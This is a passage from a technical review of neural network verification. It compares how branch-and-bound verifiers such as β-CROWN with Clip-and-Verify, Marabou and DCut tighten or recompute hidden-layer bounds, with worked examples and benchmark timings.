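| Largest safe ε, 1,000 MNIST images | 315.6 s | 233.5 s | 160 | 185 | 8.2 |
| Spacecraft docking, 491 queries with input splitting | 84.1 s | 43.9 s | 489 | 491 | 1.7 |

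Each pruning or implied phase can remove a whole subtree, so an average of 1.7 could be enough to halve the time. Elsaleh and colleagues also added a way to keep the encoded network in memory between runs, which would account for part of the gain if only the incremental version used it. On a third task, finding the pixels that determine how a network classifies a traffic sign, only 70 of 1,000 images produced conflicts to reuse. For those 70, the average explanation shrank only from 848.5 to 844.2 features.

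Both versions recompute bounds at every node, so these figures measure the effect of adding conflicts to recomputing. Marabou recomputes a subproblem's bounds before checking the stored conflicts, even when a conflict then closes the subproblem. Checking the conflicts first would avoid that work at some nodes, but the SAT solver would then start with fewer known phases and might miss some conflicts. Elsaleh and colleagues don't test this order.

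## 2025: tightening hidden-layer bounds from stored linear bounds

A stored linear bound can shrink the triangle of a neuron that stays unstable, which a stored conflict can't do. CROWN bounds a hidden neuron's value from below and above with two linear functions of the input, then concretises them into the numbers l and u. Verifiers usually keep the numbers and discard the functions. *Clip-and-Verify*, which Duo Zhou, Jorge Chavez and colleagues published in December 2025, keeps the functions and uses them to tighten hidden-layer bounds after a split, without a new backward pass for any hidden neuron. Chavez (2025) had proposed using linear constraints to speed up the search in *A linear constraint driven approach to efficiently enhancing branch and bound*, a master's thesis from that May.

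### From a split to a constraint on the input

Let L and U be the two linear functions that the root's passes give for a hidden neuron with value z. Then

L(x) ≤ z(x) ≤ U(x) for every x in the root's input box.

Like the root's numerical bounds, L and U stay valid in every subproblem.

Suppose a subproblem requires z ≥ 0. Every input in it satisfies U(x) ≥ z(x) ≥ 0. In the other half, where z ≤ 0, every input satisfies L(x) ≤ z(x) ≤ 0. Each split therefore gives a linear inequality on the input, either U(x) ≥ 0 or L(x) ≤ 0, which the verifier only has to look up.

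For a first-layer neuron, L and U both equal z, so the inequality is exact. For later neurons, the inequality may keep some inputs that the split excludes, but it never removes an input that belongs to the subproblem.

In the second small network, the stored upper bound on c is x₁ − 0.2, so the split c ≥ 0 implies x₁ ≥ 0.2. This raises the lower bounds on a and b to −0.8, the same gain as the multiplier λ gave in its first round, but without a new backward pass. Because all stored bounds are functions of the input alone, the verifier can apply an inequality on the input to any neuron, whether before the split, after it or in the same layer.

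How much a constraint says depends on which line the verifier stored. In the first small network, slope 0 gives z₃ ≥ −1 and slope 1 gives z₃ ≥ 3x₁ − 1, which is only −4 at its lowest. A verifier looking for the best number would store the first. But after the split z₃ ≤ 0, the first line says only that −1 ≤ 0, while the second gives x₁ ≤ 1/3. (It makes no difference in this network, where the half z₃ ≤ 0 closes at once, but in a deeper one it could.)

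The output can also supply a constraint. A counterexample has f(x) ≤ 0, so it must also satisfy L(x) ≤ 0, where L is the stored lower bound on f. The root's pass in the first network ended at f ≥ 0.325 − 1.125x₁, so any counterexample has x₁ ≥ 0.29. The pass failed to verify the whole box but proved the property on nearly two thirds of it. INVPROP also uses the condition f ≤ 0, but it runs new passes from the output. *Clip-and-Verify* uses the output constraint when it splits the input box, but after ReLU splits its published algorithm uses only the split constraints.

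### Relaxed clipping

The first of the paper's two algorithms, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box. Suppose x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1] and a hidden neuron has the stored lower bound 2x₁ + x₂. Over the whole box this gives −3. A split on some other neuron, whose stored upper bound is x₁ + x₂ − 1, now adds the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. Relaxed clipping then proceeds as follows:

1. To find the new lower limit of x₁, it gives every other input the value that makes the constraint easiest to satisfy. Here that is x₂ = 1, which leaves x₁ ≥ 0.
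2. It does the same for each other input, again starting from the original box. By symmetry, x₂ ≥ 0.
3. It keeps each new limit that is tighter than the old one. The box is now [0, 1]².
4. It concretises every stored bound over the new box. The lower bound of 2x₁ + x₂ rises from −3 to 0.

For a general constraint g·x + d ≤ 0 and a box with centre x₀ and half-widths εⱼ, the new limit for input i is

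−(d + Σ(gⱼx₀ⱼ − |gⱼ|εⱼ)) / gᵢ, where the sum runs over all inputs except i.

This is an upper limit if gᵢ is positive and a lower limit if it is negative. If gᵢ is zero, the constraint doesn't involve input i, so that input's limits stay the same. No smaller box contains all the inputs that satisfy the constraint.

With several constraints, the default version applies each one to the original box in parallel and keeps the tightest limits. If a lower limit ends up above the corresponding upper limit, the subproblem is empty. A slower version applies the constraints one after another, each to the box left by the previous one. For example, suppose the constraints are x₁ ≥ 0.5 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5 on [−1, 1]². The second constraint clips nothing from the original box, but when applied after the first, it lowers the upper limit of x₂ from 1 to 0.

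Tightening the bounds this way takes little arithmetic. The network with five hidden layers of width 100 has 1,000 hidden-layer bounds. Concretising one takes about 200 multiplications and a row-by-matrix product takes 10,000, so concretising all 1,000 is equivalent to 20 products, compared with 2,000 for recomputing the bounds after a first-layer split. With a single output pass taking 5 products, the factor r falls from 401 to 5, and the tighter bounds have to remove between two and three levels of a full tree instead of nearly nine. This is the faster update in the earlier timing example from *Clip-and-Verify*.

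The weakness of relaxed clipping is that a constraint can exclude much of the input box without moving any of its sides. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. If each lies in [−1, 1], requiring their sum to be at least 0 removes half the box, yet any single input can still take any value in that range if the others are large enough. The box would shrink only if the required minimum sum were above 3,070, out of a possible 3,072. Real constraints have uneven weights, so the bounds on a few heavily weighted inputs may still tighten. *Clip-and-Verify* acknowledges that the method can be less effective when there are very many inputs.

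### Complete clipping

Complete clipping skips the box and applies the constraint to one neuron's bound directly. In the example, it has to minimise 2x₁ + x₂ over [−1, 1]² subject to x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. As in β-CROWN, it subtracts the constraint with a multiplier β ≥ 0:

2x₁ + x₂ ≥ (2 − β)x₁ + (1 − β)x₂ + β.

Minimising the right-hand side over the box gives

D(β) = β − |2 − β| − |1 − β|.

| β | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
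|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound D(β) | −3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The best bound is 1, at β = 2. This equals the true constrained minimum, at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1. Relaxed clipping gave only 0 because the box [0, 1]² includes the corner (0, 0), which violates the constraint.

β-CROWN would search for this β by gradient ascent. Complete clipping finds it exactly, because D is concave and made of straight pieces, and its slope changes only where the coefficient of some input passes through zero. For a stored bound w·x + k and a constraint g·x + d ≤ 0,

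D(β) = (w + βg)·x₀ − Σ|wⱼ + βgⱼ|εⱼ + k + βd,

and the method takes four steps:

1. Compute the breakpoint −wⱼ/gⱼ for every input that appears in the constraint. In the example these are 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂.
2. Sort them.
3. Work out the slope of D on each piece. Here it is 3 up to β = 1, then 1 up to β = 2, then −1.
4. Take the breakpoint where the slope stops being positive, or β = 0 if that breakpoint is negative.

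Sorting takes most of the time, so the work grows as n log n with the number of inputs n. The verifier can also check first whether g·x + d is positive on the whole box, in which case the subproblem is empty.

A reviewer pointed out a more intuitive way to see the same calculation. At the corner (−1, −1), 2x₁ + x₂ has its lowest value, −3, and x₁ + x₂ is −2, which is 3 short of what the constraint requires. Each unit added to the sum raises the bound by 1 if it comes from x₂ and by 2 if it comes from x₁, so x₂ should rise first. It can rise by 2 before it reaches its limit, and x₁ then rises by 1. The bound rises by 2 + 2, from −3 to 1, and the optimal β is the amount that the last unit adds to the bound. This is the greedy solution to the continuous knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag with divisible goods in order of value per unit of weight.

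The slopes of the ReLU lines are already fixed in w and k, so β is the only variable. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that β-CROWN gets its tightest bounds by optimising α and β jointly. Those bounds can in principle be tighter than the ones found here, but computing them requires repeated passes through the network.

*Clip-and-Verify* works through an example of its own with two first-layer neurons,

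z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 and z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7,

where x₁ lies in [−1, 2] and x₂ in [−2, 1]. Before any split, z₂ can be as high as 5. Requiring z₁ ≤ 0 lowers its upper bound to −2.71 with relaxed clipping and to −3 with complete clipping. Either is enough to show that z₂ is off. In the paper, only complete clipping then proves the property in this half, while relaxed clipping leaves an output bound of −2. That gap arises because the example keeps a relaxation for z₁ after the split. A verifier that replaces the ReLU on z₁ with zero, as branch and bound normally does, proves the property with either method.

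### Several split constraints

A subproblem ten splits deep has ten constraints, each with its own multiplier. Complete clipping optimizes the multipliers by coordinate ascent. It starts them all at zero, then goes through them once in order, setting each to its best value while holding the others fixed. Each step is the one-variable problem above. The resulting bound is sound after a single pass, as it is when β-CROWN stops early.

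However, the result may not be the best bound available. In the second small network, take the subproblem with a ≤ 0 and b ≤ 0, which means x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. Adding these shows that x₁ ≤ 0, so the stored bound c ≤ x₁ − 0.2 should give c ≤ −0.2. With multipliers β₁ and β₂, the upper bound on x₁ is

|1 − β₁ − β₂| + |β₁ − β₂|.

This is 1 when both multipliers are zero and 0 when both are 0.5, but changing only one of them from zero never brings it below 1. Coordinate ascent therefore stays where it started and leaves c at 0.8, while solving the LP would give −0.2. Relaxed clipping doesn't help either, since neither constraint moves a side of the box.

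The order of the constraints can also affect how tight the bounds are. *Clip-and-Verify* first drops constraints that the whole box satisfies, then sorts the rest by how close their boundaries are to the centre of the box, nearest first. In a test on one ACAS property, clipping improved a hidden-layer bound about 471 million times, and sorting further tightened just under 4 per cent of these bounds. The median extra improvement was 0.03 per cent, although the largest was over 4,000 per cent.

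### Compared with Gurobi

An LP solver can handle all the constraints at once and avoid the problem with coordinate ascent. BaBSRL and VeriStable used solvers in this way for a limited number of neurons, but the problems are numerous. The developers' slides for *Clip-and-Verify* put the total at 152,000 per subproblem for a vision transformer with about 76,000 parameters. (That figure seems to count two problems per parameter. Bounds belong to neurons, so the real number may be quite different.)

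To compare speed, the developers replaced complete clipping with Gurobi in their own search and ran it on the same ACAS property. They limited the number of solver iterations in some runs, since a verifier can use a rough bound as long as it is valid. They measured error as the distance from the exact LP bound.

| Solver | Time per round | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi, 1 iteration | 2.08 s | 0.401 |
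| Gurobi, 10 iterations | 2.47 s | 0.0007 |
| Gurobi, run to the end | 2.50 s | 0 |
| Complete clipping | 0.0028 s | 0.00085 |

Complete clipping was about 880 times faster than Gurobi with 10 iterations and nearly as accurate. Even a single iteration took Gurobi 2.08 seconds, so most of its time went on preparation. The small mean error suggests that, at least on this property, coordinate ascent seldom gets stuck as badly as in the example with a and b.

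It is not entirely clear what one round contains. The appendix lists the times as per call, averaged over 30 million calls, but at 2.47 seconds each those calls would take more than two years. The times more likely refer to a whole batch of bounds, which would fit the phrase "per round" in the main text. The comparison covers only one property of a network with five inputs, and the search split the input box instead of ReLUs. Image networks have thousands of inputs and, after many ReLU splits, more constraints, so both the speed-up and the error could differ for them.

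The developers also tried PDLP, a more recent LP solver from Google that suits GPUs better. With a limit of 20 iterations, it took 6.02 seconds and stopped without a valid bound in 38 per cent of cases. PDLP is designed for single, very large LPs, but a verifier has to solve millions of small ones.

### What stored bounds miss

Clipping changes the inputs over which the verifier concretises a stored bound but keeps the bound's coefficients, which come from the triangle relaxations at the root. When a split fixes a ReLU's phase, the stored bounds of later neurons therefore still use the old linear relaxation of that ReLU.

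The second small network shows how much this can lose. Its stored bound on c is

c ≤ (a/2 + 1) + (b/2 + 1) − 2.2 = x₁ − 0.2.

After the split a ≤ 0, recomputing would replace a/2 + 1 with zero and prove the property in this half, but the stored bound still includes that term. The point x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 satisfies a ≤ 0 and the stored bound there is 0.8, so neither kind of clipping can lower the bound below 0.8. The verifier gains nothing over inheriting and has to split on c.

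In the first small network, clipping recovers part of the gain. The split z₁ ≤ 0 shrinks the range of x₁ to [−1, 0.5], and concretising the stored bounds again improves both z₂ and z₃:

| Half z₁ ≤ 0 of the first network | Upper bound on z₂ | Upper bound on z₃ | Lower bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited bounds, β-CROWN | 2 | 3 | 0.89 |
| Stored bounds after clipping | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.16 |
| z₃ recomputed, β-CROWN throughout | 2 | 0.75 | 1.45 |
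| z₂ and z₃ recomputed on the smaller box | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.7 |

Relaxed and complete clipping give the same bounds here because the corner of the smaller box where both bounds are highest also satisfies the constraint. The bound on z₂ is as tight as full recomputing would give, since z₂ is in the first layer and its stored bound is exact. For z₃, the stored function 1.5x₁ + 1.5 still allows for a contribution from h₁, so the upper bound falls only to 2.25, whereas a new pass on the same box would give 0.5.

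After clipping, the verifier runs an ordinary backward pass from f with triangles built from the new l and u, so the tighter bounds also affect the output bound. Other hidden neurons benefit less. When c ≥ 0 raises the lower bounds on a and b, the stored upper bound on c stays at 0.8, so the verifier can't continue the repeated rounds that showed this subproblem to be empty. The subproblem's output bound rises from −0.5 to −0.07 but remains negative, so the verifier still has to split, and the tree keeps its seven nodes.

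The published algorithm collects the stored linear bounds once, before the search starts. A verifier could in principle recompute them in full at a few nodes near the root and store the results for the subtrees below. Clipping in those subtrees would then use tighter linear bounds, but the verifier would need more computation and a separate set of stored bounds for each subtree.

### What runs after a ReLU split

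*Clip-and-Verify* adds clipping to the usual loop for ReLU splits. At the root, the verifier stores L and U for every unstable neuron. After each split, it looks up the constraints for all the splits on the path, then applies relaxed clipping to each child's input box and complete clipping to selected hidden neurons in that child. The other neurons' bounds can still tighten when the box shrinks. Finally, the verifier uses β-CROWN, or a version of it with cutting planes, to compute the child's output bound on the smaller box with the new hidden-layer bounds.

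So the published algorithm runs both kinds of clipping after a ReLU split, but the description of the experiments mentions only complete clipping for the benchmarks with ReLU splits. This difference may matter little in practice, because those benchmarks use images, where relaxed clipping rarely changes the box much.

The stored functions take up modest memory. For 1,600 unstable neurons and 3,072 inputs, L and U together have about 9.8 million coefficients, or 39 megabytes at 4 bytes each, and the whole tree shares one copy. Complete clipping needs more, because its memory grows with the product of the number of subproblems in the batch, the number of neurons in the largest layer and the number of constraints. With 1,000 subproblems, 4,096 neurons and 20 constraints, that product is about 82 million. This memory use is one reason to clip only some of the neurons.

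### Choosing which neurons to tighten

The verifier ranks the unstable neurons in each layer and applies complete clipping to the top k. The score is part of BaBSR's splitting score:

−ul/(u − l) · max(0, −ν),

where ν is now the average coefficient that the backward pass assigns to the ReLU's output, with its original sign. The second factor measures how strongly the output bound depends on the triangle's upper line, and it is zero when the pass uses the lower line instead.

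BaBSR's full score also includes a term for the neuron's bias, and leaving it out can reverse the ranking. At the root of the second small network, c scored 0 for splitting because its bias of −2.2 cancels the gain, but it scores 0.59 for tightening and ranks first. That is reasonable, since the loose upper bound on c keeps the output bound negative. But the score measures how much a loose triangle loosens the output bound, not whether clipping can tighten the triangle. In the half where a ≤ 0, c still ranks first even though clipping doesn't tighten its bounds.

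The developers compared this score with three simpler rules on two sets of large image classifiers. The first rule picks neurons at random, the second prefers the largest product −l·u, which is twice the triangle's area, and the third prefers the widest interval u − l. Each cell gives the average time and the average number of subproblems per property.

| Benchmark | Neurons per layer | Random | Largest −l·u | Widest interval | BaBSR score |
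|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 10 | 16.3 s, 485 | 16.5 s, 453 | 16.8 s, 420 | 16.2 s, 388 |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 18.1 s, 381 | 17.9 s, 370 | 17.2 s, 365 | 15.1 s, 342 |
| TinyImageNet | All | 22.4 s, 278 | 22.4 s, 278 | 22.3 s, 278 | 22.7 s, 278 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 26.2 s, 907 | 26.6 s, 847 | 27.0 s, 785 | 26.1 s, 726 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 29.1 s, 712 | 28.8 s, 692 | 27.7 s, 682 | 24.3 s, 640 |
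| CIFAR-100 | All | 36.5 s, 521 | 36.4 s, 521 | 36.4 s, 521 | 36.5 s, 521 |

When the verifier tightens every neuron, all four rules select the same ones, so the differences between their times, up to 0.4 seconds, show roughly how much timings vary by chance and with the work of scoring. With 10 neurons per layer, BaBSR's score led to about 20 per cent fewer subproblems than random choice but saved only 0.1 seconds, which is too little to be meaningful given that variation. With 20 neurons per layer, it saved about 17 per cent of the time compared with random choice, well beyond that variation.

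BaBSR's score was also the only rule under which going from 10 to 20 neurons per layer saved time. Under the other three rules, the extra neurons reduced the number of subproblems but slowed the search. Tightening every neuron gave the smallest trees and the longest times on both benchmarks.

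## 2025 to 2026: subproblems saved against time spent

Whether clipping is worth adding to β-CROWN also depends on whether the smaller search tree saves more time than the slower subproblems add. *Clip-and-Verify* compares verification with and without clipping, in searches that split ReLUs and in searches that split the input box. The ReLU results are the most relevant to inherited bounds, which plain β-CROWN uses throughout the search.

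### Clipping added to β-CROWN

The developers ran β-CROWN with and without clipping on the same machine, with one Nvidia RTX 5090, and used the time limits of VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition from which these benchmarks come. The cifar100 and tinyimagenet benchmarks use large image classifiers, with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters according to Zhou and colleagues. The vision transformer also contains operations other than ReLU, such as softmax, so the verifier splits those too. In each pair of figures below, the one without clipping comes first.

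| Benchmark | Verified | Most that could be verified | Average time | Average subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cifar10-resnet | 60, 63 | 72 | 9.17 s, 6.06 s | 2,106, 478 |
| cifar100 | 119, 126 | 168 | 8.15 s, 6.59 s | 1,536, 153 |
| tinyimagenet | 135, 140 | 157 | 8.65 s, 9.48 s | 831, 188 |
| oval22 | 20, 22 | 29 | 29.39 s, 28.15 s | 30,950, 20,191 |
| Vision transformer | 59%, 61% | 100% | 22.04 s, 10.81 s | 150, 85 |

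Clipping verified more properties on every benchmark, but most of the hard ones stayed open. On cifar100, β-CROWN left 49 properties unproved that might be provable, and clipping proved seven of them. (The 63 for cifar10-resnet may be one too high, because another table in the paper gives 86.11 per cent, which is 62 out of 72.)

The averages include only verified properties, so the two figures in each pair cover different sets. This matters most on tinyimagenet, where the average time rose. If the 135 properties that β-CROWN could already verify took as long as before, the five new ones would have needed about 32 seconds each, well within the 100-second limit, so the higher average doesn't show that clipping slowed anything down. On cifar100, the total time over verified properties fell from about 970 to 830 seconds even though the verifier proved seven more, so clipping made the search faster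 there.

On three smaller CIFAR-10 networks, both versions verified the same percentage of images, and probably the same images, so this is the fairest comparison in the paper. The last column shows how much clipping raised the time per subproblem, estimated by dividing the average time by the average number of subproblems.

| Network | Verified by both | Average time | Reduction in subproblems | Increase in time per subproblem |
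|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv | 45.5% | 5.26 s, 1.35 s | 12.2 times | 3.1 times |
| CNN-A-Adv-4 | 46.5% | 1.25 s, 0.62 s | 6.9 times | 3.4 times |
| CNN-A-Mix-4 | 51.0% | 1.05 s, 0.84 s | 3.2 times | 2.6 times |

The last column estimates r, the factor in the break-even rule. The estimates are probably too high. Both versions spend some time at the root before any split, and dividing this fixed time among fewer subproblems raises the measured time per subproblem. A smaller tree may also leave more of the GPU idle. Even with these estimates, the trees shrank by a factor greater than r on all three networks.

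The 96 per cent reduction in subproblems in the paper's abstract comes from a benchmark with input splitting. With ReLU splits, the largest reduction is 92 per cent, on CNN-A-Adv.

### Clipping combined with cutting planes

Cutting planes also compensate for loose hidden-layer bounds, so clipping helps less when the verifier already uses them. On CNN-A-Adv, BICCOS verified 48.5 per cent of the images with or without clipping. Clipping reduced the average number of subproblems from 3,623 to 2,074, a factor of only 1.7, and the average time from 3.91 to 3.08 seconds. On CNN-A-Mix with cuts from CPLEX, clipping removed 44 per cent of the subproblems, but the average time stayed at 10.5 seconds.

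On the larger benchmarks, BICCOS with clipping still verified the most properties. Adding clipping raised the count from 121 to 131 on cifar100, from 138 to 144 on tinyimagenet, from 25 to 27 on oval22 and from 63 to 64 on cifar10-resnet. However, Zhou and colleagues verified more properties with BICCOS alone in their own experiments, 125 on cifar100 and 140 on tinyimagenet. Against those counts, clipping adds six and four properties instead of ten and six. Both papers report the same counts for β-CROWN, 119 on cifar100 and 135 on tinyimagenet.

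On oval22, the average time of the combination rose from 31.7 to 46.5 seconds. The two extra properties would explain this only if each took about 230 seconds, so clipping may have slowed some of the others. The developers also warn that BICCOS adds noticeable overhead on networks with many classes. The cutting-plane code handles an image's properties one at a time, and a CIFAR-100 image has 99 of them, whereas clipping handles them all in one batch.

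### How long one subproblem takes

None of these runs fully recomputes the hidden-layer bounds, so the only comparison with full recomputation is the paper's example, where it takes 10 seconds per subproblem and concretising the stored bounds again takes 0.3 seconds. At those speeds, full recomputation would finish first only if it reduced the number of subproblems by a further factor of about 33, which is about five levels of a full binary tree. If the same ratio held on cifar100, where the search with clipping averages 153 subproblems, full recomputation would have to reduce that average to about five.

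The ratio is more believable than the times. The example's hidden layers are the same sizes as those of Wide, a network on which De Palma and colleagues tested BaDNB. Updating the hidden-layer bounds there took roughly 10 milliseconds per node on an older GPU, about a thousandth of the example's 10 seconds, so the two procedures must differ a great deal. De Palma and colleagues ran single passes on large batches and updated only the layers after the split, while the 10 seconds might include many tuning steps or refer to a subproblem processed alone. *Clip-and-Verify* doesn't specify which, so the example is weak evidence of how long a plain CROWN update takes.

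The developers did measure what happens as the verifier tightens more neurons. On CNN-A-Mix, they varied the number of neurons per layer that complete clipping could tighten:

| Neurons tightened per layer | Verified | Average subproblems | Average time | Time per subproblem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (β-CROWN) | 84 | 6,109 | 4.20 s | 0.69 ms |
| 20 | 86 | 4,462 | 4.24 s | 0.95 ms |
| 50 | 86 | 4,373 | 4.83 s | 1.10 ms |
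| All | 85 | 1,882 | 8.23 s | 4.37 ms |

Tightening the bounds of the first 20 neurons per layer removed 27 per cent of the subproblems with almost no increase in average time, and the verifier proved two more properties. Tightening the next 30 removed only another 2 per cent. Tightening all of them made the tree 3.2 times smaller than β-CROWN's, but each subproblem took 6.4 times as long, and the verifier timed out on one property it had proved with 20 and 50 neurons per layer. The paper's text says that these two settings saved up to 19 per cent of the time, but in its table neither has a lower average time than β-CROWN.

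Tightening the low-scoring neurons as well therefore more than halves the tree, but that isn't enough to pay for the extra work.

### The break-even rule with input splitting

The paper's experiments with input splitting, which suits networks with few inputs, cover a wider range of outcomes. In this kind of search, clipping relies on the output constraint. The results show how r varies, but they can't show what happens after a ReLU split.

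The three benchmarks are lsnc, which concerns the stability of neural controllers; acasxu, which contains the aircraft collision-avoidance networks; and nn4sys, whose networks replace components of computer systems. The complete version applies both kinds of clipping.

| Benchmark | Version | Total time | Subproblems | Reduction in subproblems | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | No clipping | 115 s | 142.3 million | | |
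| lsnc | Relaxed | 98 s | 66.4 million | 2.1 times | 1.8 |
| lsnc | Complete | 84 s | 5.3 million | 26.7 times | 19.5 |
| acasxu | No clipping | 281 s | 7.2 million | | |
| acasxu | Relaxed | 150 s | 2.6 million | 2.8 times | 1.5 |
| acasxu | Complete | 169 s | 1.5 million | 4.7 times | 2.8 |
| nn4sys | No clipping | 1,581 s | 4.4 million | | |
| nn4sys | Relaxed | 1,166 s | 2.3 million | 1.9 times | 1.4 |
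| nn4sys | Complete | 2,846 s | 2.1 million | 2.1 times | 3.7 |

The break-even rule always holds here because r is calculated from the same totals as the running times. The table does show that neither column is much use without the other. Complete clipping was worthwhile on lsnc even though each subproblem took 19.5 times as long, but not on nn4sys, where each took 3.7 times as long.

On nn4sys, complete clipping removed only another 7 per cent of the subproblems compared with the relaxed version, and made each one 2.6 times slower. The relaxed version was also faster on acasxu, although complete clipping cut the search tree by a further 40 per cent. A verifier should therefore compare a slow update with the next faster one, not only with no update.

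Tightening every neuron was the best setting on lsnc, unlike on CNN-A-Mix. In a separate test on lsnc, the total time fell steadily from 13.4 seconds with no neurons selected to 7.7 seconds with all of them selected. This is probably because the controllers have few inputs, so complete clipping has little to sort for each bound.

The time saved also depends on how hard the property is. On the easier acasxu properties, complete clipping cut the average number of subproblems from 12,615 to 6,350, but the average time rose slightly, from 1.03 to 1.10 seconds. On one hard property, it cut the number of subproblems from 5.5 million to 112,000 and the time from 19.2 to 3.6 seconds. Another hard property timed out without clipping and took 6.9 seconds with it. Averaging over a whole benchmark hides this difference, and if most of the properties are easy, tightening can look useless.

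The extreme case is a set of stability proofs for simulated flying robots, each with a three-day limit. On the first quadrotor task, α,β-CROWN without clipping timed out. Relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours with 2.6 billion subproblems, and complete clipping finished in 22 hours with 1.1 billion. On a version with a larger input region, only complete clipping finished, in 29 hours. The developers cite these small networks to argue that the difficulty of the property limits their method more than network size does, despite the memory complete clipping needs for wide layers.

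### Smaller trees that take longer

*Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) reports the opposite result for DCut, a verifier that cuts the input region along sloping hyperplanes. Like clipping, DCut uses a hidden neuron's linear bounds, L(x) and U(x), as constraints on the input. It divides the region into a part where L(x) ≥ 0, so the neuron is on, a part where U(x) ≤ 0, so it is off, and, if necessary, a part where its phase is still undecided. Unlike clipping, it then reruns bound propagation through the network for each part and keeps the tightest bounds found so far.

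Their example is a network that computes the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1, as

f(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x).

The output never exceeds 1, but halving the inputs' intervals can't prove it, because some boxes always contain points on both sides of the line y = x. DCut cuts along that line. It switches to rotated coordinates, proportional to y − x and y + x, so that it can describe the half y ≥ x with a box. The new box includes points outside the original square, so the first pass gives a loose upper bound of 1.5. But DCut has now established that both ReLUs are on. A second pass uses this in the original coordinates. The terms in x cancel, leaving an output of y, which is at most 1.

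Hjort and Rezine used the ACAS Xu networks to compare DCut with ReluVal, a 2018 verifier that splits one input at a time. DCut needed fewer subproblems in 93.53 per cent of cases but was faster in only 11.58 per cent. In one case, it proved the property with 64 verified subproblems, compared with 33,000 for ReluVal.

The authors attribute DCut's slowness to the LP solver, which it calls after every cut to find the new box. These LPs include only the inputs and the cuts, not the whole network, but solving them is still slow compared with ReluVal's simple splits. Both DCut and ReluVal propagate bounds again for every box, so the experiment doesn't compare recomputing with inheriting. It does show that the number of subproblems is a poor guide to running time, even when that number falls by a factor of hundreds.

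### What is known about depth

A deeper network can gain more from recomputing, because a split can tighten bounds in more layers and the looseness of early bounds can build up in later ones. But depth also raises r, from 401 with five hidden layers of width 100 to 901 with ten.

Concretising stored bounds avoids this growth. If the input also has 100 values, concretising every hidden-layer bound takes the equivalent of four row-by-matrix products per layer, and one output pass takes one. Both grow in proportion to depth, so r stays at 5. However, the stored bounds of later layers contain more of the root's relaxations. Clipping may therefore miss more of the possible gain in a deep network, though no published measurement from these verifiers separates the two effects.

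Comparisons across networks are inconclusive. In the runs by De Palma and colleagues, freezing the bounds enlarged the trees least on Deep, which has five hidden layers, while Base and Wide have three. But Deep was also by far the easiest to verify, so its trees may have been too small for loose bounds to matter. Complete clipping had a much larger effect on the trees for the six-layer ACAS Xu networks, but those networks are narrow and have only five inputs, and the search split inputs instead of ReLUs.

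Clipping made the tree 12.2 times smaller on one CNN-A network and 3.2 times smaller on another. These networks have the same architecture and depth but were trained differently. Training affects how many neurons are unstable and how narrowly the properties hold, and here it changed the benefit of clipping almost fourfold. On the much larger cifar100 and tinyimagenet networks, clipping made the tree 10.0 and 4.4 times smaller, within the same range.

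Counts of unstable neurons would help explain these differences, but *Clip-and-Verify* reports them only for its timing example. None of the experiments described here varies depth while keeping width, training and difficulty the same. The closest is the 2017 test by Bunel and colleagues, which measured the tightness of the bounds rather than search time and found that rebuilding the relaxation helped more on a deep network than on a shallow one.

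### Competition results and practice in 2026

VNN-COMP compares whole tools, so it offers only indirect evidence about hidden-layer bounds. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed in 2025, on 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones. α,β-CROWN, which now includes clipping, won, but it combines many methods, so the ranking doesn't show how much clipping contributed.

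The organisers ran the tools on hardware of equal cost, and each team chose its own parameters before the final test sets were public. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that tool authors again supplied the parameters. Letting teams choose their own parameters is sensible for a contest, but a difference in score may then reflect tuning as much as how a tool handles its bounds.

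Older competition scores have the same problem. *Clip-and-Verify* cites 19 verified properties on oval22 for MN-BaB, which recomputes after every split, and its own run of β-CROWN verified 20. Marabou, which also recomputes at every node, verified none on cifar100 or tinyimagenet, but it runs on CPUs and was unlikely to handle networks of that size. The quoted scores are also uncertain, since *Clip-and-Verify* gives 19 properties for Marabou on oval22 and Zhou and colleagues give 5.

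Verifiers in 2026 still differ in when they recompute hidden-layer bounds. α,β-CROWN can now keep the root's linear bounds and clip the bounds of selected neurons after each split. The incremental version of Marabou by Elsaleh and colleagues recomputes bounds at every node, and DCut recomputes them after every cut, but on networks with only a few hundred neurons.

Recomputing may also be common in newer areas with less mature methods. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) verify properties that relate two runs of the same network, such as the requirement that any two similar inputs give similar outputs. Their tool, SABRE, splits on the difference between a neuron's values in the two runs. They describe branch and bound as reapplying an approximate verifier to each subproblem, and their example verifier, RaVeN, derives its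 bounds layer by layer. Taken literally, this means computing new hidden-layer bounds at every node. The comparisons they describe, on 817 problems, concern which neurons to split, so they don't show whether SABRE would finish sooner if it inherited some of those bounds.
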